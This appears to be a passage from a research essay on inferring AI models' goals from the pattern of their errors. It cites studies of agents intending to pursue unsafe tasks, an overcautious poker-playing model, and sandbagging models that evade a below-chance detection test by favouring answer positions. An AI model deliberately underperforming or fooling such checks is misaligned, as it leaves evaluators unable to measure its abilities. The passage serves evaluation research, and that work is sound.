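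In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that a rock, or a broken model that always gives the same answer, would count as perfectly coherent. He also argues that a high random share of error is not reassuring if the remaining bias reflects a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replies that a model with very little bias seems much safer, and that he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments about superintelligent systems. According to *from drift to hot mess failures variance in long horizon*, the author has since suggested a narrower label, roughly the consistency of errors across samples.

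The choice of tasks limits the conclusion more than the label does. A science question is close to a shared test, because most goals a model might have favour the right answer. Hägele and colleagues say they don't think their tasks involved badly specified rewards, and they worry that bias would come to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. To detect a wrong goal, an experimenter would have to apply their method to tasks where the intended goal and a plausible rival favour different answers.

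### Errors that inability doesn't explain

An evaluator can also measure what an agent tries to do, whether or not it succeeds. *Just Do It!?* (2025) gives computer-use agents one score for intending to pursue a task despite signs that it is unsafe or impossible, and another for completing it. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-11B, completed 21% and 18% of these tasks but showed the intention in 84% and 89%. An evaluator who counted only completed tasks would have mistaken their lack of skill for caution.

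If a model sometimes succeeds at a task, it probably has the necessary skill. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports 515 combinations of model and task in which the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. It attributes the difference to randomness in the model's choices, since the model and task were the same across runs. This randomness, like the rationality parameter β, is part of competence, so mixed results don't reveal the model's goal.

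The direction of the errors can be more informative. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a Claude Haiku model played poker and, before acting, stated its estimated chance of winning and the rule it should follow. In about a third of its errors, the estimate was plausible and the rule correct, but the decision didn't follow from them. Almost all its errors were too cautious, whereas a model that couldn't compare the numbers should err about equally in both directions. This argument works only if the hands offer equal opportunities for both kinds of error. Otherwise random errors can look cautious, as they did on the first Danish price list. Even a real tendency towards caution needn't reflect a goal, because the model's own phrases, such as "a weak hand", seemed to influence its decisions.

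Psychologists have a stricter test for people who may be faking an impairment. On 100 questions with two possible answers, someone who doesn't know the answers gets about 50 right, so someone who gets only 30 right must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies this idea to small language models instructed to underperform. The models favoured answers in particular positions, whatever those answers were, rather than avoiding the correct ones. The test would therefore miss a model that held back this way on the block-building subtasks, and the evaluator would underestimate its ability.
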